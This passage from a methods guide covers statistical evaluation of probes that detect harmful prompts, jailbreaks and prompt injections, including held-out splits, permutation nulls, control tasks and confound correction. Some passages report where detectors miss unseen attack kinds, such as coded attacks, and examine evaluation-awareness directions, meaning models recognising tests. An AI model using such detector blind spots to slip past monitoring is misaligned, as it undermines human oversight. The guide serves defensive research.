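New templates may still resemble the old ones, so a stricter test leaves a whole family of attacks out of the training data. In *What Features in Prompts Jailbreak LLMs?*, Kirch, Weisser and colleagues (2025) applied 35 attack methods to 300 harmful requests and trained probes to predict which prompts would succeed, rather than which were harmful. The probes did well on a random split that included every method, but transfer to methods left out of training was inconsistent and sometimes worse than guessing. Attack methods differ greatly in how often they work, so a probe that recognises the method can predict success fairly well, but only for methods it was trained on.

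Akhi's text classifier also did much worse on new kinds of attack. Akhi left three kinds out of the training data: attacks written in code, attacks that split an instruction into pieces, and attacks in other languages. Accuracy fell from 100% to 75.5%, compared with 66.0% for calling every prompt malicious. The classifier still caught every attack of the kinds it was trained on, but only 18% of those written in code.

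Akhi then added 24 examples of coded and split attacks to the training data. To check whether the classifier had only memorised their templates, Akhi tested it on attacks with different introductory phrases, encodings and other template parts. It caught all of them, and its accuracy on this test rose from 80.6% to 97.6%. However, Akhi also wrote harmless requests in code, and the share that the classifier correctly passed fell from 92.0% to 9.3%. It had learned to treat code as a sign of attack, because every coded prompt in the training data was malicious. Holding out templates can't reveal a cue that all the templates share, so researchers also need to test harmless prompts that contain it.

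How the harmless prompts are split matters too. *Detecting and Mitigating Query-Based System Prompt Leakage Attacks* (2026) left each of four attack families out of training in turn, and its detector caught 99.98% of the unseen attacks on average with no false positives. The detector may well generalise, but the researchers divided one pool of harmless prompts between training and testing, so a detector that recognised this pool and flagged everything else would have done just as well.

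### Leaving out whole datasets

Leave-one-dataset-out testing (LODO) holds out harmless sources as well as harmful ones. Fomin applied it to a benchmark of 18 datasets with about 105,000 prompts, 47% of them malicious. Two of the datasets contain attempts to extract a password and use the same system prompt, so Fomin merged them to keep that prompt from appearing in both the training and test data. For each of the resulting 17 datasets, Fomin trained a logistic regression on the other 16 and tested it on the one left out.

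The comparison was five-fold cross-validation, with every dataset on both sides of each split:

| Model | AUROC, cross-validation | AUROC, LODO |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.996 | 0.912 |
| Gemma-3-27B | 0.999 | 0.920 |
| Qwen-3.5-4B | 0.998 | 0.845 |
| Qwen-3.5-2B | 0.998 | 0.829 |

Cross-validation made the four models look interchangeable. Under LODO, the two larger ones were clearly ahead.

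Fomin pooled the LODO scores from all 17 runs because 11 of the datasets contain only one class and so have no AUROC of their own. The pooled AUROC compares prompts scored by different classifiers, so it can fall just because one classifier gives higher scores overall than another. This can't explain the whole gap, since the LODO AUROC within a single dataset with both classes was as low as 0.655.

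Six datasets come with their own official test sets. For these, Fomin compared a probe that had seen the dataset's training portion with one that had never seen the dataset, using Llama-3.1-8B:

| Dataset | Share malicious | Accuracy, dataset in training | Accuracy, LODO | Gap in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| jayavibhav | 50% | 94.5% | 69.1% | 25.4 |
| mosscap | 100% | 99.5% | 79.4% | 20.1 |
| qualifire | 40% | 95.8% | 77.8% | 18.0 |
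| enron | 0% | 99.2% | 82.6% | 16.6 |
| deepset | 37% | 80.2% | 77.7% | 2.5 |
| safeguard | 30% | 97.9% | 96.7% | 1.2 |

The two accuracies in each row come from different samples of the dataset, so small gaps between them may only reflect that difference. The largest gap is on a dataset that is half malicious, where recognising the source would not reveal the label. Across five mixed datasets, leaving out the one that is 95% malicious, the gap between cross-validation and LODO accuracy averaged 12.5 points. Datasets with only one class therefore can't fully explain the gap.

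Detection rates also vary widely between datasets and models, which the averages don't show. The Llama probe caught 90.8% of AdvBench but only 42.8% of HarmBench, although both consist of harmful requests. On InjecAgent, which contains injections hidden in tool output, detection was 98.9% with Llama-3.1-8B and 0% with Qwen-3.5-2B. Anyone planning to use such a probe should check its score on each dataset, especially the one most like the expected traffic.

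### Can the activations reveal the source?

Training a second classifier to predict which dataset each input came from is a quick way to check whether a probe could exploit the source. In Fomin's benchmark, this classifier was right 89% of the time using Llama's last layer, as mentioned earlier, and 86% using layer 27, whereas guessing would be right about 6% of the time.

The classifier's accuracy rose to 97% when it used features from a sparse autoencoder, a separate network that rewrites each activation as a long list of numbers, nearly all of them zero. Researchers hope that each number, or feature, corresponds to one recognisable concept. Fomin's autoencoder has 131,072 features, of which about 47 are active for a typical token.

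Some of this information about the source is legitimate, because password extraction and email injection are different attacks. Fomin found some overlap between the dataset classifier and the harm probe. The 16 directions that best identified the dataset contained 9.2% of the harm probe's weight, compared with 0.4% for 16 random directions.

To look for individual shortcuts, Fomin measured how much the weight of each autoencoder feature depends on a particular dataset. If wⱼ is the weight of feature j in a classifier trained on everything, and wⱼ⁽⁻ⁱ⁾ is its weight when dataset i is left out, the feature's retention is

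rⱼ = the smallest value of wⱼ⁽⁻ⁱ⁾ / wⱼ over all datasets i

For example, a feature whose weight falls from 2.0 to 0.06 when one dataset is left out has a retention of at most 0.03. A negative retention means the feature switches to counting towards the other class.

Fomin called a feature a shortcut if its retention was below 0.5. By this standard, 28% of the 50 features with the largest weights were shortcuts on Llama and 44% on Gemma. The Llama figure ranges from 14% with a cut-off of 0.3 to 56% with a cut-off of 0.7. A feature can also have low retention without being a shortcut. If only one dataset contains examples of password extraction, a feature that correctly detects it may lose most of its weight when that dataset is left out.

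Removing the 14 Llama shortcuts changed the average AUROC on the mixed datasets by only 0.001, so Fomin does not blame shortcuts for the gap. Fomin suggests that other features may make up for the missing ones. Seven standard corrections also failed to close the gap. LODO shows that performance drops on a new dataset, but explaining the drop takes further experiments.

### Match the split to the claim

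The right split depends on the study. A company that expects to keep seeing the same few templates may care most about performance on new requests in those templates, while a claim about harm in general requires testing on new attacks and new sources.

| Held out of training | What a high score supports | What could still explain it |
|---|---|---|
| Individual prompts | The probe separates more prompts from the same mix | Familiar requests, templates or sources |
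| Base requests | It works on new requests in known templates | Recognising the templates |
| Templates | It works on known requests in new templates | Recognising the requests, or a cue common to all the templates |
| Requests and templates | It works on new requests in new templates of a known kind | A cue common to that kind of attack, or the harmless source |
| Attack families | It works on new kinds of attack | The harmless source |
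| Datasets | It works on new collections | Habits that many collections share |

These splits can be combined. In the imaginary study, all the harmless prompts come from one chat log, so besides holding out requests and templates, the team should test on harmless prompts from other sources, preferably including some in unfamiliar templates.

### When LODO is too harsh or too lenient

LODO can underestimate the performance of a detector that will be trained on more relevant data before it is used. After the merger, Fomin's benchmark has only one dataset devoted to password extraction, so when that dataset is left out, the probe has no other from which to learn this attack. The resulting 79.4% is a fair estimate for an attack that nobody anticipated, but too pessimistic for a company that would train on password extraction before using the probe. Datasets may also define "malicious" differently,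 in which case a probe can be marked wrong for following the definition it was trained on.

Leave-one-dataset-out (LODO) evaluation is too easy a test when the training data still includes datasets that closely resemble the held-out one. AdvBench and HarmBench both contain direct harmful requests, and their activations are similar. When Fomin held out one at a time, the probe's average accuracy on them was 71.1%. Holding out both lowered it to 44.6%. For jailbreaks and indirect injections, holding out the whole category changed accuracy by only about one percentage point.

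LODO also fails to separate prompts that appear in more than one dataset, because leaving out one dataset keeps the copies in the training data. Fomin found that 10.5% of the prompts were exact duplicates across datasets, all of them harmless. Researchers should therefore remove duplicates across the whole benchmark before running LODO, and treat datasets with a common origin as one. For most of the models, Fomin also picked the layer with the best LODO accuracy, which makes the reported scores slightly optimistic.

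Even a perfect LODO score is little evidence of how well a detector will handle attackers who adapt to it, because the held-out prompts are fixed and were written without seeing how the detector would respond.

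## Choose the null and count the independent units

Even with a suitable test set, a researcher has to choose what to compare a probe's score with and estimate how uncertain that score is. Researchers usually compare an AUROC with 0.5 and treat every prompt as independent. Both choices often make a result look stronger than it is.

### Shuffling the labels

A permutation test estimates the null by shuffling the labels. The researcher randomly reassigns "harmful" and "harmless" among the prompts, reruns the whole analysis, records the score and repeats this many times. If A is the real score and B the number of shuffles, the p-value is

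p = (1 + number of shuffles that score at least A) / (B + 1)

If none of 200 label shuffles reaches the real score, p is 1/201, or about 0.005. *The Anatomy of a Truth Direction* (2026) reports this value for a direction that separates true statements from false ones. The statements came in pairs, so the shuffle swapped labels only within pairs.

Label shuffles should keep related prompts together. In the crossed design, the ten templated copies of a request always share a label, so the imaginary team should change that label for all ten at once. Shuffling the copies separately would treat them as independent and usually make the null distribution too narrow.

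A small p-value means that the activations contain something related to the labels, which could be a confound. Shuffling the labels breaks their link to harm, but also their link to length, source or template. A probe that recognised only the ten wrappers would score about 1.00 with the real labels and about 0.5 with shuffled ones, so it would pass the test easily.

### Shuffling within groups

To test whether a probe detects more than prompt length, the researcher can shuffle labels only among prompts of similar length. In the earlier example, 80 of the 100 harmful test prompts and 20 of the 100 harmless ones are long. Every such shuffle keeps those proportions the same, so a flag for long prompts still has an AUROC of 0.80. A probe that can detect length must therefore beat about 0.80, not 0.5. *Using permutations to detect, quantify and correct for confounding* (2018) calls this a restricted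 permutation and shows that confounding moves the centre of the null distribution away from 0.5.

*Using permutations to assess confounding in machine learning applications for digital health* (2018) also uses the average of this null to measure how much a classifier has learned from the confound. *Measuring the effects of confounders in medical supervised classification problems* (2019) objects that the shuffled labels are still related to the real ones, which exaggerates the confound. In the example, on average 68 of the 100 prompts labelled harmful after a shuffle are actually harmful (80 × 0.8 + 20 × 0.2), compared with 32 of those labelled harmless. A perfect harm detector that ignored length would therefore have an AUROC of 0.68 on the shuffled labels. *Causality-based tests to detect the influence of confounders* (2019) also concludes that the method can give biased estimates of confounding.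 It is safer to use this null only to test whether a probe detects something beyond the length groups.

Zhang and colleagues used this kind of shuffle to test the difference between refusal rates for harmful and harmless encoded prompts. The difference exceeded the null by 0.13 to 0.43 on three models, and the fourth model had no difference. In their first attempt, they had subtracted the AUROC of prompt length from refusal rates, which are on a different scale, so they rejected results without really testing them.

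Shuffling labels within templates or sources works the same way, provided each template or source contains both classes. In the imaginary team's original data, every templated prompt is harmful, so shuffling within templates leaves the labels of those prompts unchanged, and no other null would help.

### Control tasks

A flexible probe can learn a task from its training labels even if the model doesn't represent the property of interest. To measure this, Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, studied probes that label words by part of speech. Their control task gave each word in the vocabulary a random tag that stayed the same wherever the word appeared. A probe could learn these tags only by recognising each word and memorising its tag. Selectivity is accuracy on the real task minus accuracy on the control task.

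| Probe | Part of speech | Random tags | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2% | 71.2% | 26.0 points |
| Network with one hidden layer | 97.3% | 92.8% | 4.5 points |

The two probes looked equally good on the real task, but the network was much better at memorising. Ordinary shuffling would not have revealed this difference, because if every occurrence of a word had its own random tag, nothing learned in training would help on the test data, and both probes would do no better than chance.

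*Probing via Prompting* (2022) questions what selectivity measures. Its new probe scored 74.5% on a control task, so it appeared to be the least selective of the probes compared, although another test had suggested the opposite. The paper disputes the assumption that random tags rule out any contribution from the model, because the activations identify the word. A high control score may therefore reflect the activations as well as the probe. In a study of harmful prompts, the control is still useful because it shows how much a probe can gain by recognising familiar items.

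Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *When Words Are Safe but Actions Kill*, ran such a control on instructions for household robots. Each instruction puts an object somewhere, and some combinations are dangerous, such as a metal fork in a microwave. The dataset contains 650 combinations in 10,000 sentences, balanced so that neither the object nor the place gives the answer. For the control, the researchers reassigned the labels among the combinations without regard to physical danger. These are the AUROCs:

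| Split | Real labels | Reassigned labels |
|---|---|---|
| Random | 0.905 | 0.735 |
| Combinations held out | 0.718 | 0.398 |

On the random split, a probe could reach 0.735 by memorising combinations. Holding out combinations removed that advantage and pushed the control below 0.5 because the combinations were balanced. If a fork is in equally many safe and unsafe combinations, holding out an unsafe one leaves mostly safe ones in the training data, so the probe learns to treat forks as safe. The fair comparison for 0.718 is therefore the control's 0.398.

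Controls can also target a single confound. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) tests probes that predict whether an activation from a model's written reasoning will help when inserted into another run. Activations from earlier in the reasoning help more often, so a probe could score well from position alone. One control gives every activation at a position the same random label, which measures how well a probe can exploit position. The other shuffles the real labels within each position. All 50 probes scored higher than the second control, by an average AUROC of 0.284 on one model and 0.263 on the other. A study of harmful prompts could run both controls with templates in place of positions.

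### Random directions

A difference-of-means direction has no weights tuned to the test labels, but even a random direction can separate two collections of inputs well above chance, much as random gene signatures predicted cancer outcomes. In Noël's study of evaluation awareness, random directions had an average AUROC of about 0.60 at a single layer, with scores below 0.5 reflected above it (for example, 0.4 counted as 0.6).

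Let δ be the difference between the class means and V the total variance within a class, summed over all d coordinates. Along a random direction, the squared distance between the means averages |δ|²/d, and the variance averages V/d. The number of coordinates cancels, which leaves

d′² ≈ |δ|² / V, with AUROC = Φ(d′/√2)

If |δ|² is 6% of V, d′ is about 0.24 and the AUROC is about 0.57. With Noël's measurements, the formula gives an average of 0.570, but the observed average was 0.599, so it is only a rough guide. A wide gap between the collections, whatever its cause, raises the score of every direction that isn't at right angles to it.

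The angle between two probes also needs a null before it can show that a model represents two kinds of danger differently. In their robot study, Wang and colleagues trained one probe on instructions with openly dangerous wording and another on instructions that were dangerous only physically. The two sets of weights were 76° apart. When the researchers randomly divided the same unsafe instructions into groups of the same sizes, the angle averaged 60°, with a standard deviation of 1.6°. None of the 200 random divisions reached 76°, so the two kinds of instruction do differ. However, the extra 16° could come from vocabulary, because the researchers had sorted the instructions with a list of 25 keywords, and random groups have no systematic difference in keywords.

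Tsatsos found that distillation, which trains a model on a stronger model's outputs, rotated the direction from safe to unsafe prompts by 30° to 35°. To judge whether this was unusual, he built 38 other directions from labels unrelated to safety, such as whether a prompt began with "How". They rotated by similar amounts, so the change was not specific to safety.

### Inputs and models that lack the signal

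A floor can also be set by running the probe where the claimed signal can't exist. Zhang and colleagues fitted a probe to plain prompts and applied it to 15 encodings of them. It passed a permutation test on 14. They then measured its scores on control encodings that the model could not decode, where any separation must come from something other than the decoded content. They set the floor at the average control score plus two standard deviations, and only two encodings scored above it. They had first used the highest control score as the floor, but the highest score tends to rise with the number of controls. As explained earlier, this floor does not detect overlap between the training and test prompts.

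A probe on a different model can also provide the baseline. *From Behavior to Mechanism* (2026) used a 70-billion-parameter model's activations to predict which prompts would derail its responses. Accuracy, averaged over the two classes, was 83–87% in the later layers, far above the permutation null. But a probe on a 1-billion-parameter model that had never produced those responses reached 72%, because the prompts that derailed the larger model were more ambiguous. The larger model's activations therefore added at most 11 to 15 points, and the paper notes that some of that gain may come from representing the same prompts in more detail.

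### The best of 32 layers

A simple calculation shows how much picking the best layer can inflate a score. Hai and Li (2026), in *When and Why Do Linear Bias Probes Fail?*, give the variance of the AUROC when the scores are unrelated to the labels and have no ties. With n₁ prompts in one class and n₂ in the other, it is

σ² = (n₁ + n₂ + 1) / (12 n₁ n₂)

With 100 prompts per class, the variance is 201/120,000, so the standard deviation is about 0.041. The highest of 32 independent draws from a normal distribution averages 2.07 standard deviations above the mean, so the best of 32 independent layers would average about 0.5 + 2.07 × 0.041 = 0.585.

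Real layers are correlated, which lowers this figure. Noël estimated that each of 15 models had the equivalent of between 4.0 and 44.5 independent layers. The best of four independent layers would average 0.542.

Choosing the best layer can't explain the imaginary team's 0.99. It matters more for weak signals, small margins over a baseline and claims about where in the model a signal appears. *Controlled Evaluation of EEG Foundation Models* (2026), a study of models that process brain recordings, reports that choosing the layer on test data raised the peak score by 0.034 on average and by as much as 0.191. In 9 of 36 comparisons, an intermediate layer seemed to beat the output only because of this choice. The effect was smaller in *Character Information in Language Models* (2026), where the average increase ranged from 0.001 to 0.019 across tasks.

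Nested selection avoids the problem by choosing the layer again within each training set. Tsatsos divided XSTest into eight groups of related prompts and held out one at a time. For every layer, he fitted a direction on six of the remaining seven groups and scored it on the seventh. He repeated this until each of the seven had been used for scoring. He then trained a probe on all seven groups at the layer with the best average score and tested it on the held-out group. On Llama-3.1-8B, the chosen layer ranged from 12 to 23.

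If the evaluation data are entirely separate, it is enough to choose the layer once on the training data. *Probing and Steering for Safety-Relevant Behaviours in Large Language Models* (2026) describes comparing 32 layers by cross-validation that kept pairs together, then testing on other datasets. Layer selection needs to group the data in the same way as the final test. In the robot study, Wang and colleagues chose layer 25 using random splits and then used it for the held-out combinations, so the 0.718 may be slightly optimistic.

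Another option is to repeat the entire layer search in every shuffle of a permutation test, as *The Anatomy of a Truth Direction* describes for 29 layers. This makes the p-value fair, because the test compares the observed maximum with the maximum from each shuffle, but the reported score is still inflated.

Nested selection also shows how uncertain the choice of layer is. In *Code Correctness Is Linearly Decodable from LLM Hidden States Before Generation* (2026), the most common choice was selected in only 16 of 50 splits. When Noël resampled the test prompts, the best layer varied across a median of 26% of the model's depth, and as much as 83%. A claim that a model represents harm "at layer 17" should therefore include the range of layers chosen.

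### A floor for evaluation-awareness scores

Noël combined several of these ideas to re-examine directions for evaluation awareness. Manek had published the directions' scores and released the 204 pairs of prompts used to compute the directions. The score was the largest value of |AUROC − 0.5| over all layers, so a direction that ranked everything backwards counted as a success. If aᵢ and bᵢ are the activations for pair i, the original direction is the average of aᵢ − bᵢ. Noël randomly reversed the sign of each difference before averaging, which should remove the intended meaning but keep the prompts, the method and the choice of layer.

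On average, these scrambled directions reached 70% to 116% of the published scores across eight comparisons. Manek's released code contained two prompt formats for each of four models and no record of which had produced the results, so both were tested. One model's published score was more than two standard deviations above its floor with the first format, and two other models' scores were with the second, so no model passed that threshold with both. For the smallest model, the published score of 0.211 was 2.07 standard deviations above the floor with one format and 0.18 with the other.

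In a wider comparison that included directions for refusal, only 3 of 11 combinations of model and concept beat the floor by two standard deviations. The refusal directions had AUROCs near 1.0, which left them little room to beat a high floor. For example, if scrambled directions averaged 0.35 with a standard deviation of 0.08, a direction would need to score 0.51, but the highest possible score is 0.5.

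Scrambling can also leave the real signal in place. If every pair had the same difference, reversing signs at random would give either the original direction or its reverse, which this score treats alike. Manek's pairs vary a lot, so this is unlikely to explain the results on them. The direction from a single pair has a cosine of only 0.138 with the full one (1 would be identical and 0 at right angles). But Noël also built pairs that put identical task text in two wordings, and a single pair of that kind gives a cosine of 0.9925. The more the count of 3 in 11 depends on pairs like these, the weaker it is as evidence.

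Published scores that don't exceed a floor give little reason to believe that a model is aware of being tested. They don't show that it is unaware, and Noël doesn't claim that they do.

### Prompts that share a template

Prompts in the same template tend to get similar scores, so 500 of them contain less information than 500 unrelated prompts. Suppose n harmful prompts are spread evenly over some templates, with m in each. Every score has variance σ², and r, the intraclass correlation, is the correlation between two scores from the same template. The variance of the sum contains n variances of σ² and n(m − 1) covariances of rσ². Dividing by n² gives the variance of the average:

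(σ²/n) × [1 + (m − 1)r]

The expression in square brackets is called the design effect. For the imaginary team's 500 prompts in 10 templates, m is 50. If r is 0.3, the design effect is 1 + 49 × 0.3 = 15.7, and the 500 prompts give about as much information as 500/15.7 ≈ 32 independent ones. A confidence interval calculated as if all 500 were independent is about four times too narrow.

Writing more prompts in the same templates barely raises the effective number, which would still be only 33 with 50,000 prompts. Spreading the original 500 over 20 templates would raise it to 61. The prompts also share base requests, which lowers the effective number further. If prompts with the same request had a correlation of 0.2, the effective number for the original 500 prompts would be about 29.

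These figures apply to claims about templates in general. If a company cares only about these ten templates, it can treat them as fixed, so the differences between them add no uncertainty.

The design effect is exact for an average, such as the share of attacks caught, but not for an AUROC. A cluster bootstrap works for both and doesn't require an estimate of r. It draws whole templates at random with replacement, keeps all the prompts in each, and recalculates the score. Suppose a detector catches all 50 prompts in nine templates and none in the tenth, so it catches 90% overall. The usual 95% interval, which treats the prompts as independent, is 87% to 93%. Resampling templates gives 70% to 100%, because the failing template appears zero to three times in most draws.

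With only ten templates, resampling them would give an interval nearly a fifth too narrow for a normally distributed average. If requests matter too, the team should resample both templates and requests. In the crossed design, it should keep each harmful request with its harmless counterpart.

### Folds, seeds and datasets

Cross-validation scores are not independent because their training sets overlap. Any two of Tsatsos's eight training sets share six of their seven groups of prompts. He calculated ordinary intervals from the eight scores but warned that they were too narrow by an unknown amount. He therefore relied more on agreement between four model families and on a separate set of 2,474 prompts.

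Repeating cross-validation with new random seeds adds even less, because it only divides the same data differently. Hai and Li tested this on pure noise with the method they use to look for social bias in activations. Treating five seeds as independent produced false positives 22% to 37% of the time, although the test was meant to allow 5%. Averaging the seeds and treating the average as a single result still gave 7% to 10%, because cross-validation had widened the null distribution by a factor of 1.20 to 1.31. They therefore multiply the standard deviation in the formula above by 1.4. With 100 prompts per class, this raises the AUROC needed for significance from 0.567 to 0.594.

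A small study can also miss a real signal. Even with a single held-out test set of 100 prompts per class, the true AUROC must be at least about 0.60 for a significance test to detect the signal 80% of the time. If a probe fails to beat the null in such a study, that is weak evidence that the model lacks the information.

For claims about new datasets, the number of datasets matters more than the number of prompts. Suppose a probe beats a text-only baseline by an average of 0.03 AUROC across nine datasets, with a standard deviation of 0.05 between datasets. The standard error is 0.05/√9 = 0.017, and the 95% interval, using Student's t distribution with eight degrees of freedom, is −0.008 to +0.068. Adding thousands of prompts to each dataset would not shrink this interval much if the true gains differ between datasets.

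Counting wins avoids assuming that the gains are normally distributed. If the probe and the baseline were equally good, the probe would have an even chance of winning on each dataset. Winning on all nine has a two-sided p-value of 2/512, or 0.004. Eight wins give 0.04, and seven give 0.18. These p-values assume that the results are independent, but in leave-one-dataset-out testing, any two of the nine training sets share seven of their eight datasets. Closely related collections such as AdvBench and HarmBench should also count as less than two independent datasets.

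With very few units, the p-value depends heavily on the test. Tsatsos reports p = 0.035 for a pattern seen in all four model families. A sign test, which only counts how many families show the pattern, could not give a two-sided p-value below 2/16, or 0.125, with four families. He describes the pattern as exploratory.

### Thirty-six ways to word a test

The choice of prompts used to build a direction also adds uncertainty, which a larger test set does not reduce. Noël wrote six ways of telling a model that it was being tested and six ways of telling it that it was in ordinary use, then combined them into 36 pairs, all used with the same tasks. For each of four Qwen2.5 models, Noël built a direction from each pair and scored every direction on the same 400 prompts.

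Earlier studies had disagreed about whether evaluation awareness rises or falls with model size. Either answer was possible here. These three sets of scores use the same description of a test and change only the description of ordinary use:

| Description of ordinary use | 0.5B | 1.5B | 3B | 7B | Correlation with log size |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent partway through a task | 0.170 | 0.176 | 0.189 | 0.217 | +0.94 |
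| Model behind an application | 0.158 | 0.170 | 0.247 | 0.130 | −0.02 |
| Private everyday chat | 0.242 | 0.187 | 0.186 | 0.188 | −0.82 |

Over all 36 wordings, 21 correlations were positive and 15 negative.

Noël used generalizability theory, a method from psychological testing, to measure how much the wording mattered. It divides the variation in scores into parts due to the thing being measured, here the model, and parts due to how it is measured. The model accounted for 0.8% of the variance. Much of the rest was interaction between model and wording, which means that the ranking of the models changed with the wording.

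The reliability of a comparison between models is

reliability = M / (M + W/k + P/n + R/(kn))

where M is the variance between models, W the interaction between model and wording, P the interaction between model and test prompts, and R the remainder. The study averages over k wordings and n sets of test prompts. A reliability of 1 would mean that the scores reflected only lasting differences between models. With one wording and one set of prompts, it was 0.018. Since W was 13.4 times as large as P, unlimited test prompts would raise it only to 0.021, and unlimited wordings to 0.541. Noël estimates that about nine wordings would give a reliability of 0.80 if the models differed as much as the published scores suggest.

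Four models are too few to establish a trend, so the change of sign could be noise. If the slopes were pure noise, there would be an 83% chance that all six descriptions of a test produced trends in both directions, as they did. Splitting the test prompts in half gives stronger evidence that the slopes are not pure noise. The 36 slopes from one half had a correlation of 0.78 with those from the other, so for these four models the slope depends consistently on the wording. But both halves use the same models, so the correlation doesn't show how other models would behave.

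Noël repeated the experiment on two more model families. Both signs appeared again, but the model's share of the variance was 3.2% for Qwen3 and 13.1% for OLMo-2, so the 0.8% figure does not hold across model families. It also depends on the 36 wordings, which Noël designed rather than sampled from those researchers use.

These percentages describe directions for evaluation awareness and may not apply to detectors of harmful prompts. But a team comparing how well several models distinguish harm can run the same check. For each model, it can build a separate direction from each of several pairs of harmful and harmless collections, score every direction on the same test prompts, and see whether the models rank in the same order whichever pair is used.

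## Adjust for a confound after the data are collected

Sometimes a researcher can't rebuild the data. The attacks may come from a competition that has ended, or a company may have shared activations without the prompts. The researcher then has to correct for the confound in the analysis.

### When no correction can work

Suppose every harmful prompt is long and every harmless one is short. Let h be 1 for a harmful prompt and 0 otherwise, and let ℓ be 1 for a long prompt and 0 otherwise. Suppose also that harm and length together add

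αh + βℓ

to one coordinate of the activation. Since h = ℓ for every prompt, this equals (α + β)h. If the class averages differ by 3, α could be 3 and β 0, or the other way round, and these prompts can't settle which. Collecting more prompts of the same two kinds wouldn't help.

Correcting for a confound requires overlap between the classes, with both harmful and harmless prompts at the same values of the confound. If the harmful prompts have 200 to 400 tokens and the harmless ones 10 to 50, a researcher can still fit a line to each class and extend it across the gap, but the result depends on assuming that the relationship stays linear where there are no data.

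Fomin's benchmark largely lacks overlap between source and label, because only six of its 17 datasets contain both malicious and benign prompts.

### Regressing the confound out

Confound regression predicts each coordinate of the activation from the confound and keeps what is left over. For coordinate j and confound c, the researcher fits a straight line and subtracts it:

corrected xⱼ = xⱼ − (aⱼ + bⱼc)

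If the fitted line is 2 + 0.01 × tokens, the predicted value for a 300-token prompt is 5, and subtracting it from an actual value of 5.4 leaves 0.4. The researcher then trains the probe on the corrected activations. Adding length to the probe's inputs would not have the same effect, because the probe could then use length directly.

Snoek, Miletić and Scholte (2018), in *How to control for confounds in decoding analyses of neuroimaging data*, tested confound regression on brain scans of 217 people. They wanted to predict gender without relying on brain size, which alone predicted gender with an F1 score of about 0.8. When they fitted the regression to all the scans before cross-validation, scores fell below chance in every test on one type of scan and in some tests on the other. In simulations on pure noise, accuracy fell to 0% when the confound matched the label perfectly and there were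 1,000 features.

Fitting the line to the whole dataset makes each corrected feature exactly uncorrelated with the confound across the training and test data combined. If a feature happens to rise with the confound in the training data, it must fall as the confound rises in the test data. When the confound is correlated with the label, the classifier therefore learns a pattern that reverses in the test data. ComBat gave overly pessimistic results on gene data for the same reason.

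The solution is to fit aⱼ and bⱼ on the training data in each fold and apply the same line to the test data. With this change, Snoek and colleagues got scores at chance on noise, and scores on the scans that were above chance but lower than without correction. *Confound Removal and Normalization in Practice*, another study that predicts sex from brain scans, also found that fitting within folds gave estimates closer to performance on new data.

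Even a correctly fitted regression can remove some of the harm signal. Suppose length has no effect on a coordinate and harm raises it from 0 to 1. In the imaginary study, 80% of the long prompts and 20% of the short ones are harmful, so the coordinate averages 0.8 for long prompts and 0.2 for short ones. The regression attributes this difference to length, and subtracting it shrinks the gap between the harmful and harmless averages from 1 to 0.64. A lower score after the correction therefore does not prove that the probe relied on length.

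### Traces that regression leaves behind

A linear regression on prompt length can't remove every effect of length. If a coordinate jumps when a prompt passes 200 tokens, part of the jump remains after the correction, and a probe can use it. A nonlinear regression may remove more of it.

The correction can also put information about the confound into the features. Hamdan, Love and colleagues (2023), in *Confound-leakage*, tested an extreme case in which the label itself served as the confound. A small decision tree that predicted whether a bank's customers would open a term deposit had an AUROC of 0.75 before the correction and 0.98 after it. When they first shuffled the features, so that the features held no information about the customers' choices, the AUROC was 0.48 before the correction and 0.99 after it.

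Correcting for a confound can make the label easier to predict, because the correction subtracts a slightly different amount from each group. If a feature takes only whole numbers and the amounts are 2.31 and 2.28, the corrected values have different decimals, and a decision tree can use them to separate the groups. Across ten datasets, decision trees improved after the correction on eight and small neural networks on seven, while logistic regression got worse, as expected when a correction removes information about the label.

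Linear probes are therefore safer than nonlinear ones after this correction. Sparse-autoencoder features need particular care because nearly all of them are zero on any given input. The correction turns each zero into −(aⱼ + bⱼc), from which a nonlinear classifier can recover the confound c. Repeating the analysis with shuffled activations can expose this leak, although Hamdan and colleagues give an example that this check misses.

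### Reweighting and subsampling

Subsampling, which includes the histogram matching described earlier, discards prompts until the confound no longer predicts the label. Reweighting keeps every prompt but counts some more than others. To make length independent of harm, each prompt gets the weight

w = P(label) × P(length group) / P(label and length group)

The imaginary study has 400 long and 100 short harmful prompts, and 100 long and 400 short harmless ones. A long harmful prompt gets a weight of 0.5 × 0.5 / 0.4 = 0.625, and a short harmful one gets 0.5 × 0.5 / 0.1 = 2.5. Each of the four groups then has a total weight of 250.

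Unequal weights make estimates noisier. The effective number of prompts is roughly (Σw)² / Σw², which is 640 here, compared with the 400 that subsampling would keep. If there were only five short harmful prompts and five long harmless ones, each of those ten would get a weight of 50. Together they would carry half the total weight, and the effective number would be about 40. With no such prompts, the formula for the weights would divide by zero.

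The researcher must also apply the weights to the test set, because a probe that relied on length would still score well on an unweighted test set. Reweighting also depends on the few short harmful prompts being typical of short harmful prompts in general, and it balances only the confounds that the researcher has measured.

Subsampling to remove a confound can inflate a classifier's score by discarding the cases that are harder to classify. Snoek and colleagues discarded 46% of one set of brain scans to break the link between brain size and gender. They expected scores to fall, but many rose for this reason. In a simulation they chose to show the effect clearly, accuracy rose from 0.589 to 0.801, because the classifier was wrong about 75% of the discarded cases and 20% of the retained ones.

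They conclude that subsampling is unsuitable for correcting a confound, and they extend the warning to samples matched in advance. This seems too strong for harmful prompts. A matched subset can still show whether a probe separates harmful from harmless prompts of equal length. But the probe may score differently on the prompts left out, so the researcher should report that score too.

### Removing the directions that predict the confound

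Another method trains a classifier to predict the confound from the activations and then deletes the direction it uses. If u is that direction, with length one, the corrected activation is

x′ = x − (x · u)u

This works well if the confound and harm lie at right angles. When they are correlated in the data, the classifier for the confound also tends to pick up harm. Suppose an activation has just two coordinates, the first +1 for harmful prompts and −1 for harmless ones, and the second +1 for long prompts and −1 for short ones. If seven-eighths of the long prompts are harmful and seven-eighths of the short ones are harmless, the averages are (0.75, 1) for long prompts and (−0.75, −1) for short ones. The difference-of-means direction for length is therefore (0.6, 0.8). Removing it leaves only the position along (0.8, −0.6):

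| | Long | Short |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful | 0.2 | 1.4 |
| Harmless | −1.4 | −0.2 |

Most prompts are long and harmful or short and harmless. The gap between those two groups on the harm coordinate has fallen from 2 to 0.4. Length still matters, since a short prompt scores 1.2 higher than a long one of the same class. But long and short prompts both average zero, so a second search for a length direction by difference of means would find nothing.

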